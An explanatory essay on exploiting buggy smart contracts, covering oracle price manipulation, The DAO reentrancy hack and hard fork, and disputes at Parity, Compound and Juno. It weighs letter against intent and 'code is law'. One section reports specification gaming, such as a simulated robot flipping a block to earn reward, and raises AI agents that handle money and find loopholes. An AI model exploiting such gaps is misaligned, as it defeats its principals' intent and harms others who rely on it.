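# Exploiting buggy smart contracts: how courts and communities judge letter against intent, and what this means for AI agents

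## What does it mean to exploit a contract that does exactly what its code says?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money or other digital assets and transfers them automatically when the conditions in its code are met. These programs usually do what their developers intended, but sometimes the code permits something they did not intend, and someone uses it to gain something of value while the program runs exactly as written. Programmers call this an exploit, whether or not it is lawful. Blockchain communities, criminal courts and civil courts have been deciding whether such exploits are lawful since 2016, and their answers differ.

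### How a smart contract moves money

A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers, with no bank or other owner in charge. *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology* (De Filippi and Hassan, 2018) describes it as an append-only database, in which participants can add entries if enough of the network agrees but nobody can alter old ones. New entries go in as batches called blocks. On Ethereum, the network where smart contracts first caught on, operators called validators assemble and check the blocks. Each validator locks up a deposit in the network's currency, ether, and can lose some of it for breaking the network's rules. To check a transaction, validators confirm that the sender signed it and can pay for it, and that the code produces the stated result. They don't judge whether the deal is fair. They can also see transactions that are still waiting to enter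 a block and profit from the order in which they place them, according to the *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024).

In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (1997), Nick Szabo proposed building contractual clauses into hardware and software so that breaking them becomes expensive. He described the vending machine as an early ancestor of the smart contract, because anyone with coins can use it and the mechanism itself dispenses the goods.

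An Ethereum contract works in much the same way. A user sends a transaction that calls one of the contract's functions, the validators run that function, and if the conditions hold, the money moves in the same step. No person reviews the request first. The Ethereum website's *Introduction to smart contracts* presents this as the main benefit, since nobody has to wait for a person to interpret the result, but it also means that nobody can notice an odd request before the money moves.

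The code is also hard to correct. Once a contract is on the chain, its code stays as it is, and the developer version of *Introduction to smart contracts* says that users cannot reverse their interactions with it. *Smart Contract Immutability* (Rickard, 2022) lists several workarounds. In one, the contract runs code from another contract, and its owners can change its behaviour by pointing it at a replacement. Owners who could do that at will could also rob their users, so many projects put changes to a vote and then impose a waiting period.

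That caution can delay a fix. In February 2026 the lending service Moonwell began using a wrong price for one of its tokens. A monitoring firm noticed within four minutes and cut new borrowing to almost nothing. But correcting the price required a five-day vote and delay, and forced sales of borrowers' collateral continued meanwhile, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, a post on a site that chronicles losses in the industry.

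### A loan in which every line runs correctly

Suppose a lending contract holds $1.6 million in dollar-pegged coins. Anyone may deposit a token called Fern and borrow up to 80% of its value. Borrowers don't provide names or credit histories, so the collateral has to protect against default. A borrower who disappears with $80 leaves $100 of Fern behind.

The contract values the Fern using a price from an oracle, a service that feeds outside data to a smart contract. This oracle reports the price in a single small trading pool, which holds 100,000 Fern and $100,000. Traders can swap one for the other, but the number of Fern times the number of dollars must stay the same (here 10 billion, ignoring fees). The price is the number of dollars divided by the number of Fern, so one Fern costs $1.

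A trader now pays $400,000 into the pool. It holds $500,000, so its Fern must fall to 20,000, because 500,000 × 20,000 is again 10 billion. The trader walks away with 80,000 Fern, and the price stands at 500,000 ÷ 20,000, or $25. The trader deposits all the Fern with the lender and asks for $1.6 million. The contract then runs as follows:

1. Record the deposit: 80,000 Fern.
2. Read the price from the pool: $25.
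3. Multiply the two: $2,000,000.
4. Take 80%: $1,600,000.
5. Compare the request with that limit and with the cash in hand, and pay.

The trader never repays the loan. Other owners of Fern see the pool paying $25 per Fern and sell into it until the price returns to $1. In total, they sell 80,000 Fern for $400,000. The lender has no cash left, only Fern worth $80,000. The trader's net gain is $1.2 million, the other sellers' is $320,000, and the lender has lost $1.52 million.

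No step in the list contains a mistake. The pool's price really was $25 at that moment, and the arithmetic is right. What failed is something the code could not test. Werner and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of decentralised finance, give each set of contracts a list of intended properties, each of which is either true or false at a given time. Write P for the property that no loan exceeds 80% of what its collateral is worth. Whether P holds depends on facts on the blockchain, such as who deposited what, and on facts outside it, such as what Fern is really worth. The contract has access to the first and only to an estimate of the second. An exploiter gains from the difference:

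P(facts on the chain, true outside facts) ≠ P(facts on the chain, estimated outside facts)

P is true at the reported price of $25 but false at $1, where $1.6 million has been lent against collateral worth $80,000. Werner and colleagues point out that their definition depends on intention. A large purchase that moves a pool's price does not exploit the pool, because its designers expected traders to move prices and other traders to move them back. The same purchase becomes an exploit when a lender relies on that price.

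The trader's risk depends on whether all the steps fit into a single transaction. If they do, they succeed or fail together, and failure costs only a fee. The trader doesn't even need to have $400,000, because a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within one transaction, can supply it. A lender can prevent this version by averaging the price over several hours. The trader then has to keep the price up while everybody else sells, and may lose a great deal. Werner and colleagues call the single-transaction version a technical exploit and the longer one an economic exploit, and they argue that purely technical fixes can't eliminate economic exploits.

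Real attacks can involve more extreme numbers than the invented ones. In September 2026, someone set up a thinly funded pool for NSTR, the token of the lending service Nostra, and the distorted price entered Nostra's price feed. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) cites one independent reconstruction in which collateral worth about $421 supported a loan of roughly $3.5 million. Price manipulation is no longer the main method, however, at least in attacks that use flash loans. *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports on research that traces 55% of flash-loan losses to flaws in the protocols' own logic.

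### Coding errors, design flaws and missing rules

Lawyers have long distinguished the letter of a rule from its intent. For a smart contract, the letter is what the code executes, and the intent is what its makers or users meant it to achieve, as far as others could recognise it. A loophole is a gap between the two that lets someone comply with the letter and defeat the intent. How the gap arose affects who looks responsible.

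A coding error is a difference between a program and its design. Moonwell had one in February 2026. The design called for the dollar price of cbETH, a token worth slightly more than one ether. That price was roughly $2,200, but the program left out the multiplication by the dollar price of ether and reported the bare ratio, about 1.12, as $1.12. Automated traders seized borrowers' cbETH at that price and left about $1.8 million of bad debt. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a code change that a Moonwell contributor wrote with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic. Plain programming mistakes account for 13 of the 28 exploits that Werner and colleagues tabulate, most of them from 2020 and early 2021. Professional auditors had missed many of these mistakes.

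A design flaw is a bad decision that the code implements correctly. The Fern lender has one because somebody chose to take the price from a pool where $400,000 could move it 25-fold. Moonwell made a similar choice when it accepted MAMO, a token with about $1 million in daily trading, as collateral. *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base*, from the trade outlet The Defiant, blames that decision by the people who govern the service.

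A contract may lack a rule for a case that nobody considered. Szabo warned of this in a 1997 essay, using the example of a car whose electronic keys pass to the bank when the owner stops paying. Szabo adds that the program should make an exception for a car doing 75 on the freeway. De Filippi and Hassan explain that code is especially prone to this problem because programmers have to fix its categories in advance, whereas legislators can write in general terms and leave judges to apply them to situations the legislators never foresaw.

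The loss at Moonwell in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. *Moonwell $8.7M mMAMO Exchange Rate Inflation Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026), an analysis for a security firm, reconstructs the attack. The attacker deposited about 15.1 million MAMO, worth some $160,000, and got receipt tokens that each stood for a share of the MAMO in the contract. Moonwell had capped deposits at 20 million MAMO, but the cap did not apply to tokens sent directly to the contract's address. The attacker sent another 53.4 million that way, which multiplied the MAMO behind each receipt by 3.68. Meanwhile, heavy buying drove the price that Moonwell accepted from about one cent to 40 cents. The original deposit then counted as $22 million of collateral (15.1 million × 3.68 × $0.40). Moonwell lent up to half of that, and the attacker borrowed $11 million.

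The thin market was a design flaw. The cap covered only deposits, either because a rule was missing or because someone decided that was enough. Anmol notes that nobody has publicly settled which, and the ledger records transfers but not what the developers intended.

The kind of mistake matters when assigning blame. If it was a coding error, the lender can often show that the program departed from its design document. If the design itself was flawed, the lender's position is weaker, because an exploiter can reply that the lender got the contract it asked for. If a rule was missing, there may be no document to settle the question, and the argument depends on what any sensible person would have thought the contract was for.

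### What "code is law" has meant

Exploiters and their defenders often answer all this with the slogan "code is law". It began as a warning from Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, that software regulates behaviour whether or not any legislature has acted. Lessig (1999) took that as settled in *The Code Is the Law* and asked how code would regulate, and whether it would do so openly. De Filippi and Hassan summarise the underlying theory as four forces that constrain people: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online is code.

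A constraint isn't right just because code imposes it. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, argued that people choose what code does and that the public should test those choices against constitutional values. One example was RealJukebox, a music program that secretly searched its users' hard disks and reported back to the company. The code allowed this, but Lessig suggested that the law treat the data as the user's property, so that taking it without permission would be theft.

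Smart contracts gave the phrase a different meaning. De Filippi and Hassan observe that older software enforced rules that existed somewhere else, such as copyright. A smart contract can be the whole agreement. If there is no other text for the code to contradict, it is hard to say what would count as an error. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) explains that, as a result, the code prevails in a dispute, and a flaw that makes a contract behave unexpectedly is a feature. On this reading, the Fern trader did nothing wrong.

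The strongest supporters of "code is law" have often stopped short of claiming that it makes exploits legal. Ethereum Classic is the network that kept the original ledger when Ethereum reversed the exploit of The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts. Its *Declaration of Independence* (2016) uses "code is law" to mean that nobody may reverse or modify past transactions for any reason. A month later, in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, Arvicco (2016) compared the principle to gravity and left legality to the legal system. A piano pushed out of a window will fall, but if it kills a passer-by, the person who pushed it can't defend themselves in court by saying they broke no law of physics.

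The community's later statements go further. Ethereum Classic's undated page *Code is Law* says that the code has final authority over what happens on the chain and that users accept whatever logic a contract contains, including mistakes. But it acknowledges that stealing cryptocurrency is illegal in many places, and that someone who believes in the principle can support returning stolen funds while opposing any reversal on the ledger. In *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, Burns (2025) calls the principle a "moral commitment", meaning a commitment to the permanence of the record.

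These claims have different implications for Fern. Lessig's observation holds, because the contract's code determined who could borrow and how much, but it doesn't establish whether anyone was to blame. Under the claim of finality, the $1.6 million payment stays on the ledger, but the police can still investigate the trader. In blockchain debates, the phrase now usually means that whatever the code permits is legitimate, and only this claim would give the trader a defence.

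The best argument for treating the code as final is that its terms were public and everyone who used the contract chose to. But the *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* points out that most users have no means of checking what a contract's code does or finding its weak points beforehand, so their consent is weak. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) reports a broader objection from the legal scholar Diver, that code governs people more effectively than law does but lacks law's procedures for making a rule legitimate before it applies and its remedies for when the rule goes wrong.

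### Specification gaming and the question of fault

Artificial intelligence researchers have also run into the gap between letter and intent. They use the term "specification gaming" for cases where an AI system scores well on the objective or instructions its designers gave it, but in a way they did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is difficult, so the system earned the reward by flipping the red block over where it lay, which put the bottom face on top.

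Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which had found a way to do what the designers literally asked. They add that the false assumptions behind such failures often involve details the designer never thought of and so wrote no rules for. Hardly anyone would blame the robot, but the Fern trader was a person who could see what the lender's 80% limit was for. AI agents that take instructions in ordinary language and handle real money fall somewhere between the robot and the trader, and researchers have begun to measure what they do when they find a loophole.

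Each case raises the same question. When a machine follows an instruction exactly and the result defeats the instruction's purpose, is the fault with whoever wrote the instruction or whoever took advantage of it? If an AI agent is involved, its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, could also be at fault.

So far, blockchain communities, criminal courts and civil courts have answered this question for smart contracts, and each has different powers. A community can reassign the money through a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that all participants must adopt to stay on the same chain. Criminal courts decide whether to punish the exploiter, as in the prosecution over the trading platform Mango Markets, where a judge overturned the convictions. Civil courts decide whether someone who lost money gets any of it back, and a person acquitted by a criminal court may still have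 to repay it. Ethereum's community had to decide first, in the summer of 2016, after money had begun draining from The DAO.

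## Why did Ethereum reverse the DAO exploit, and why did some refuse?

The DAO was an investment fund with no managers. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote its code and launched it on Ethereum in the spring of 2016. For 28 days anyone could send ether to the contract and receive tokens. Token holders would then vote on proposals from new companies, and the contract would pay the ones they approved. About 11,000 people put in more than $150 million, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* (2024). The DAO Wiki recorded a balance of about 11.7 million ether, and Osterrieder (2025) puts the fund's peak holding at 14% of all ether in existence.

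A holder who disagreed with the majority could leave by calling a function named splitDAO, which moved their share of the ether into a new fund with the same code, called a "child DAO". The designers included this function so that a majority could not trap a minority's money. The exploit of 17 June 2016 used it.

### Terms that put the code first

The fund's website described all this in plain English and added a page of terms. The lawyer Andrew Hinkes quoted them in *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights*, published in Bitcoin Magazine within days of the exploit. Under the terms, the code prevailed wherever it conflicted with the English description: "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation." No other document could add obligations or guarantees, and the descriptions were only educational. Anyone who did not understand the code, or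 did not agree to it, was not supposed to buy tokens. The page also warned that bugs might cost holders all their ether.

By accepting these terms, investors gave up in advance the usual argument after a coding error, that the program departed from its design.

A second passage on the website, however, named Slock.it's online code repository, rather than the copy on the blockchain, as the sole source of the terms. The notes in that repository, which survive in blockchainsllc's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Framework*, explain that "contract" is only a programming convention and do not claim that the code is legally binding. Hinkes therefore doubted whether investors had a contract at all, but he had no doubt that the code would prevail if the English contradicted it.

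### How one share became thousands

The bug belongs to a type that programmers call reentrancy. A contract pays out before it updates its record of what it owes, and the recipient uses the gap to ask again. This is possible because the recipient on Ethereum may be another contract, and sending it money can set its code running. In simplified form, the split function did this:

```
split(holder):
    share = ether owed on record[holder]
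    send share to the holder's child DAO
    pay the holder any reward     # runs the holder's own code
    record[holder] = 0
```

Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether and the attacker's contract owns tokens worth 10. The attacker calls the function, which sends 10 ether to the child DAO and then pays the reward. However small the reward is, paying it runs the attacker's contract, which calls the function again. The first call has not reached its last line, so the record still shows 10, and the fund sends another 10 ether.

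| Call | Attacker's share on record | Left in the fund | In the child DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 990 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 980 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 970 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 700 | 300 |

When the attacker's contract stops calling, each unfinished call runs its last line and sets the record to zero, but the ether has already gone. Ethereum's limits on nested calls allowed only about 30 rounds in one transaction. The real attacker got around this limit by moving the tokens to a second account before the calls finished, so the fund zeroed an account that was already empty. The attacker could then move the tokens back and use them in another transaction. Putting the function's last line before the two payments would have prevented the exploit.

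The problem was known before the attack. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a post on a computer science blog, points out that an audit of Ethereum had identified it. The programmer Peter Vessenes described it publicly on 9 June. Three days later, Slock.it's Stephan Tual assured investors in the title of a post that no DAO funds were at risk (Gerard, *The DAO*). A developer proposed a fix on 14 June, but the attack came before it was in place.

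The exploit drained about 3.64 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, worth between $50 million and $60 million. The ether went into a child DAO, which had to go through a creation period before anyone could withdraw from it, whereas most exploiters have their money as soon as the transaction ends. Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, announced the attack the same day and estimated in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that the attacker could withdraw nothing for about 27 days. Without that delay, the attacker could have taken the ether before the community decided what to do.

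A group of friendly programmers, or white hats, then used the same bug to drain the rest of the fund before anyone else could. Slock.it had suggested a counter-attack of this kind, and Hinkes objected in Bitcoin Magazine that the suggestion treated the exploit as a legitimate function of the system. He had a point, since the code processed the attacker's and the white hats' withdrawals in the same way. But the white hats meant to do something different with the ether, and most people in the community called their withdrawals a rescue and the attacker's a theft.

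### The open letter

On 18 June an open letter signed "The Attacker" appeared online. *Ethereum: DAO - "The Attacker"* (nettime's substance investor, 2016), a mailing-list post, preserves the full text. The writer said they had studied the code, found "the feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and used it. They quoted The DAO's terms at length, threatened legal action against anyone who froze the money, and mentioned an unnamed law firm that had supposedly found everything lawful.

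Nobody has proved who wrote the letter. BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, noted that it lacked a proper signature and might have come from an impostor. Gerard thinks it was probably just trolling. But the argument doesn't depend on who made it, and BitMEX conceded that the writer was "not necessarily wrong".

The letter describes the extra ether as an intentional reward for creating child DAOs. This claim is weak, because no investor would design a fund that pays people to leave with everyone else's money. The letter's other claim, which rests on the terms, is much harder to answer. If the code contains all the terms, it doesn't matter what the designers wanted, including whether they meant the extra ether as a reward.

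One reply on Reddit used the "code is law" argument against the attacker. Its author, writing as a miner, said they had reviewed the attacker's contract and decided not to enforce it. (Miners did the work on Ethereum in 2016 that validators do now.) They argued that Ethereum's own code lets miners choose which transactions to include, and that the attacker knew this when choosing to use the network. A commenter reposted the reply beneath an essay on the blogging site Steemit that called the "code is law" argument against a fork inconsistent.

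This works as a rebuttal, but it justifies very little. If an act is legitimate whenever the code permits it, the attacker may take the ether and the miners may take it back, but the miners may also take anybody else's. The miners' supporters needed a reason from outside the code to explain why the miners should act against this account and not another.

### Why the freeze failed

Buterin first proposed a soft fork, a stricter set of rules that miners can impose by majority. Miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. No past transactions would be reversed, and the attacker's ether would be frozen while people decided what to do.

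Miners voted on the freeze through their software. Each block has a cap on the computation it can contain, measured in units called gas, and miners can move the cap slightly up or down. According to *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016), supporters' machines would lower the cap from 4.7 million, and the freeze would begin if the cap was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000. Doing nothing counted as a vote against the freeze.

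Mining pools, in which many people combine their machines, had to decide how to cast their joint vote. According to figures quoted in the forum thread *DAO soft fork voting on Ethpool & Ethermine*, miners with 57,404 units of computing power backed the freeze, miners with 17,223 opposed it, and miners with 229,242 had not voted. One miner complained that less than 19% of the pool was about to decide the whole pool's vote. Another replied that people who stay away from a polling station aren't counted as voting no. People disagreed about how to treat non-voters again when ether holders voted in July.

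The freeze failed because it would have let attackers flood the network for free. Users normally pay for every step of computation, which makes flooding expensive. On 28 June, two days before the freeze was due, Hacking Distributed (2016) showed how an attacker could avoid paying. The attacker writes a transaction that performs a million pointless calculations and touches the frozen fund only at the end. A miner has to run the whole transaction to discover that the rules forbid it, and then has to discard it without collecting a fee. The attacker can even offer a huge fee to get to the front of the queue, knowing they will never have to pay it.

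Scanning transactions in advance would not have helped much, because a program can hide which contract it will call. The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that funded much of the network's development, confirmed the flaw the same day. In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) suggested that miners vote against the freeze until someone found a better solution.

Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) argued that the denial-of-service flaw in the proposed soft fork affects any attempt by a majority of miners to block transactions based on what those transactions do when they run. Without the soft fork, the community could either do nothing or change the ledger itself. An earlier post on the blog had estimated that investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money without any fork.

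### The vote and the hard fork

*To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the plan for a hard fork on 15 July. At block 1,920,000, new software would move all the ether from a list of accounts, covering The DAO and its child DAOs, to a refund contract. Token holders could then withdraw one ether for every 100 tokens. The fork would leave the exploit in the record and would not reverse anyone's unrelated payments.

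Wilcke wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that the Foundation could not make this decision. The community would vote through Carbonvote, a website that weighted each vote by the ether in the voter's account. The result would determine whether Geth, the Foundation's software, adopted the fork by default, though users could override the setting.

The last count before the fork showed 87% in favour, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. That is a share of the ether used to vote, not of all ether, and Wilcke's announcement set no minimum turnout. Ethereum Classic's founders later called the vote unrepresentative and complained that its organisers had described it as unofficial until a day before relying on it. That complaint was fair, because a holder who thought the poll was informal had little reason to vote. The result is good evidence of what the participants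 wanted, but not of what everyone else wanted.

Miners' choices are better evidence, since miners risked losing income if they chose the wrong chain. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners were on the new chain after the fork on 20 July. The fork moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the white hats' funds. CoinDesk counted 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours, which returned about 43% of the money.

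The remaining miners kept the old chain going, and it became Ethereum Classic. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016), which committed the Foundation to the new chain, explained that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on each chain. Both chains accepted the same signed transactions, so when someone sent coins on one, a stranger could copy the payment onto the other. The exploiter's child DAO still held its 3.64 million coins on the old chain after the fork. A Reddit thread of 25 July, which Gerard cites, reported that the attacker had withdrawn them.

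### Was the majority right?

Supporters of the fork could start from the purpose of the split function, which hardly anyone disputed. Every investor understood it as a way to leave with one's own share, and so did the white hats. The attacker must have understood this too, since the method depended on receiving the same share again and again. The intent was therefore much clearer than in most contract disputes.

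The scale of the harm is a weaker argument for reversing the exploit. Ether fell from over $21 to about $13, and Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, calculated that this wiped out more than half a billion dollars. Much of that loss fell on people who had never bought a DAO token. The DAO's investors were among the earliest enthusiasts for a technology less than a year old, and a post on Hacking Distributed predicted that a heavy loss would set back smart contracts in general.

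Hinkes replied in Bitcoin Magazine that the bug was The DAO's problem and had hurt Ethereum only by lowering ether's price. He pointed to Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange whose customers lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Bitcoin's users did not reverse the losses, and bitcoin recovered. The comparison is imperfect because no 27-day lock held the Mt. Gox coins in place, but it weakens the claim that Ethereum could not have survived the loss. Justifying a reversal by the size of the loss also excludes victims of small exploits, who may have been wronged in the same way.

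Those who refused mainly wanted to preserve neutrality. Ethereum Classic's founders admitted in their Declaration of Independence that rescuing the investors "felt right" at first glance. But they argued that every ether should be worth the same, whoever holds it, and that the fork had made some ether worse than the rest because of a moral judgement about its owner. They asked "who is to say what is right and wrong?" in a worldwide community with many laws and customs.

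This objection is strongest against the people who ran the process. Hinkes understood that many Foundation members had invested heavily in The DAO, and some were its curators, who vetted proposals. The Foundation's developers also wrote the fork software and chose its default setting. The objection is weaker against the outcome, because nobody had to accept the fork, and those who refused got better terms than shareholders or citizens usually get when they lose a vote. They lost the name and the Foundation's support, but they kept a working network and all their coins on it.

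Hinkes also worried about precedent. If a fork could reverse this transaction, he asked, when would one reverse his own, and for what reason? The circumstances of 2016 were unusual because one contract held a seventh of all ether, and the disputed money stayed for weeks in accounts that developers could list. Few later exploits would meet both conditions. But the majority did not write these conditions down as a rule, so anyone who feared another fork had nothing to rely on. Ethereum Classic did adopt a rule, which permits changes to the protocol only to repair or upgrade the technology. The open letter's bolder prediction, that any fork would permanently destroy confidence in Ethereum, turned out to be wrong.

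The remaining objection to the fork is that investors had already agreed that the code prevailed over any description of it, and had accepted the risk of bugs. Supporters of the fork had several responses to this, some better than others.

One reply is that the terms govern "The DAO Creation", which could mean only the sale of tokens and not what happened to the ether afterwards. This reading is possible but strained, and there is no sign that it moved many voters. A better reply is that accepting a risk does not make the result legitimate. A driver who parks under a sign warning of thieves has not agreed to give them the car. A warning about bugs also makes sense only if the code can be wrong, which is impossible if the code alone defines what the parties agreed.

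Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, quotes a more literal answer from the legal scholar Adam Kolber, who argues that people who agree to follow the code in the broad sense, including the network's code, have also agreed to the possibility of a hard fork. Grimmelmann adds that a program means what its community of users agrees to treat it as meaning. The DAO's terms referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", and after 20 July two blockchains could be described that way. This argument is correct about how blockchains work, and it shows that the majority could change the ledger without breaking the agreement. Like the miner's reply on Reddit, however, it leaves open whether they should have.

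The terms were also an arrangement only among The DAO's investors, and most of the miners and ether holders who decided whether to reverse the exploit had never agreed to them. Hinkes (2021) later argued that clauses deferring to code may never be absolutely binding but can still work in most cases, because they make suing less worthwhile. But nobody had to sue in 2016, because the people who controlled the ledger could reverse the exploit themselves, regardless of the terms on the fund's website.

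The majority followed the purpose of the split function even though the written terms expressly favoured the code. This makes The DAO a harder case than most that came later. The trading platform Mango Markets, for example, had no terms of service, so nobody could claim that its users had agreed to let the code prevail. Most of Ethereum's miners were unwilling to leave the ether with the attacker despite The DAO's explicit clause, so an exploiter who has only the code to point to should not expect other users to accept it as permission.

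Support for such rescues may have been temporary. About three years later, The Defiant reported on a poll about how much ether a hack would have to involve before people would support another fork to recover it. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63% answered that intervention is never acceptable. However, the fork they were considering was more drastic than the DAO fork, because it would have undone everything on the chain since the hack.

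## When have blockchain communities since overridden the code, and when have they refused?

In November 2017, sixteen months after the DAO fork, a bug locked ether worth about $150 million, nearly three times the value of what The DAO's attacker had drained. Ethereum's users refused to rewrite anyone's balance this time, and have not done so for any exploit since. Communities on newer networks have been much more willing to intervene. They have confiscated tokens, emptied exploiters' accounts and, in August 2026, erased almost two hours of everyone's transactions.

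### Parity's locked wallets

Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, offered a wallet contract that needed several people's signatures for each payment. The wallets ran most of their code from one shared contract, called a library. Nobody owned the library, so a stranger was able to claim ownership and then call its self-destruct function, apparently by accident. Every wallet that relied on it stopped working. According to Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has 'no intention of splitting Ethereum' over 513,000 stranded ETH*, this left 513,000 ether that nobody could spend.

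In April 2018, Parity's developers proposed a repair called Ethereum Improvement Proposal 999 (EIP-999). A hard fork would restore working code at the library's address, which would let the owners use their wallets again without taking anything from anyone else. The intent was also at least as clear as in 2016, because nobody puts money in a wallet to lose access to it for good.

The main objection concerned fairness. In the proposal's discussion thread, *EIP-999*, one participant wrote that Parity had designed its wallets to depend permanently on a library that was later deleted, and asked whether people should get special treatment for having a lot of money. Users often lose ether by mistyping an address, and nobody forks the network for them. Much of the locked ether belonged to Polkadot, another project of Parity's co-founder Gavin Wood, so opponents also had reason to question who would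 benefit. The same participant promised to keep an unforked chain running, which was a believable threat because Ethereum Classic already existed.

In a poll that weighted votes by ether, about 55% opposed the proposal and 39% supported it. Brave New Coin reported that Parity then said it had no plans to go ahead with a change that would split the chain.

Parity's chief executive, Jutta Steiner, tried again a year later, but the ether is still locked. Ethereum had just added an instruction called CREATE2, and Steiner told Fortune (2019) that the vulnerability would basically not have existed if developers had had it in 2017. She argued that the community had fixed the tools and should also fix the harm the old ones had caused. But anyone who lost money to a flaw that later tools prevent could make the same argument, so it doesn't answer the complaint about special treatment.

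### Compound's appeal to its users

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum that rewards lenders and borrowers with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the service. In September 2021 they unanimously approved Proposal 62, which changed how the contract distributed rewards, and the new code began paying some users far too much. Because Compound's rules delayed any change by at least seven days, the voters could not stop the overpayments until a fix took effect in October.

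In a Twitter message quoted in Fortune (Morris, 2021), Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, asked the recipients to return the tokens and told them to keep 10% "as a white-hat". Otherwise, he wrote, the payments would be reported to the US tax authority as income, and "most of you are doxed", meaning that he could find out who they were.

Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* reports that users returned 163,000 COMP, worth about $50 million, and kept 200,000. They therefore returned about 45% of the tokens they had claimed. Another 130,000 went unclaimed.

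Some of the users who claimed nothing may not have noticed the money, so Blockworks is generous in comparing them to people who receive the code to a stranger's front door and don't try to open it. It is just as hard to tell why others gave the money back. Leshner had offered a reward and made a threat in the same message, so the 45% is poor evidence of how many people thought the money was not theirs.

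Compound had little choice but to ask. Its voters could change Compound's own contracts, but they could not take tokens out of users' accounts.

### Juno's cap on free tokens

A 2022 dispute on the Juno network at first looks like a case of letter against intent. Juno gave away its first tokens to people who had staked ATOM, the token of a related network called Cosmos Hub. (Staking means locking up tokens to help secure a network.) Each person or organisation could get one JUNO per ATOM, up to 50,000, but the software could only apply that limit to each address. One holder received tokens at 52 addresses and then moved them all to one. The holder had followed the code and received about 2.6 million JUNO, 52 times the limit.

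In March 2022 Juno's core developers asked token holders to take back all but 50,000 of one holder's tokens. Their proposal, *Correcting the gamed stakedrop* (2022), relied partly on the stakedrop's rules and partly on the danger the holder posed. The holder alone had half the votes needed for a quorum and could have emptied Juno's trading pools within ten minutes of unlocking the tokens. The developers also feared that the holder would win validators' loyalty by staking with them.

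The dates weaken the accusation that the holder gamed the giveaway. Blockworks' *Juno Network Stakeholders To Decide Fate of Whale's Millions* points out that the ATOM had to be staked before 18 February 2021, but Juno did not announce the giveaway until July. Without inside knowledge, the holder could not have spread ATOM over 52 addresses in February to get around a cap announced five months later.

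The developers answered that it made no difference whether the holder had broken the limit "willingly or unwillingly". This is reasonable if the only question is who should own the tokens, since someone who receives a bank transfer by mistake has to return it, however innocent they are. But the claim in the proposal's title, that someone had gamed the giveaway, is an accusation about intent.

Some people opposed the seizure whether or not the holder had acted deliberately. The pseudonymous founder of Osmosis, a trading service, wrote that "people who game airdrops [token giveaways] deserve to keep their money" and that token holders should blame Juno's team instead of the recipient. Another community member, known as Kavaskous, thought a single confiscation would do little harm but worried that repeated ones would be damaging.

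The proposal passed with 40.85% of the votes. Another 33.76% were against, 3.59% were vetoes (which count as stronger opposition), and 21.79% were abstentions. Juno excludes abstentions when calculating a majority, so the yes side had 52% of the remaining votes. Turnout was about 71%, so holders of roughly 29% of the eligible tokens voted for the seizure.

The holder then came forward as CCN, an organisation that said it managed the money for clients. According to Blockworks' *Juno's DAO Votes To Confiscate $35M in Tokens From Whale*, CCN had not gamed the giveaway, but the community now had a different reason for taking the tokens. CCN was a virtual currency exchange service, and Juno had deliberately excluded exchanges.

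The new reason fitted the facts better, but it came after the first vote and left the purpose of the cap unclear. If the ATOM belonged to dozens of clients, a limit per person might have allowed each of them a share. CCN offered to pass the tokens on to its clients once an independent auditor had checked their identities, which would have broken up the large holding that the developers had called dangerous. Only 3.6% voted for this. The voters may not have trusted CCN to keep its word, but the result suggests that concentrated power was not their only worry.

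Proposal 20, which carried out the seizure, passed in April with 71.2%. The upgrade was supposed to move about 3 million JUNO to a community-controlled wallet, but whoever prepared it pasted in the wrong value, and the tokens went to an address that nobody could use. According to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Juno accidentally transfers $36 million in seized funds to inaccessible wallet address*, Daniel Hwang, who helped run one of the validators, admitted that they should have checked the code they were running. The upgrade had run exactly as written, so the community soon began voting on a second hard fork to override the mistake.

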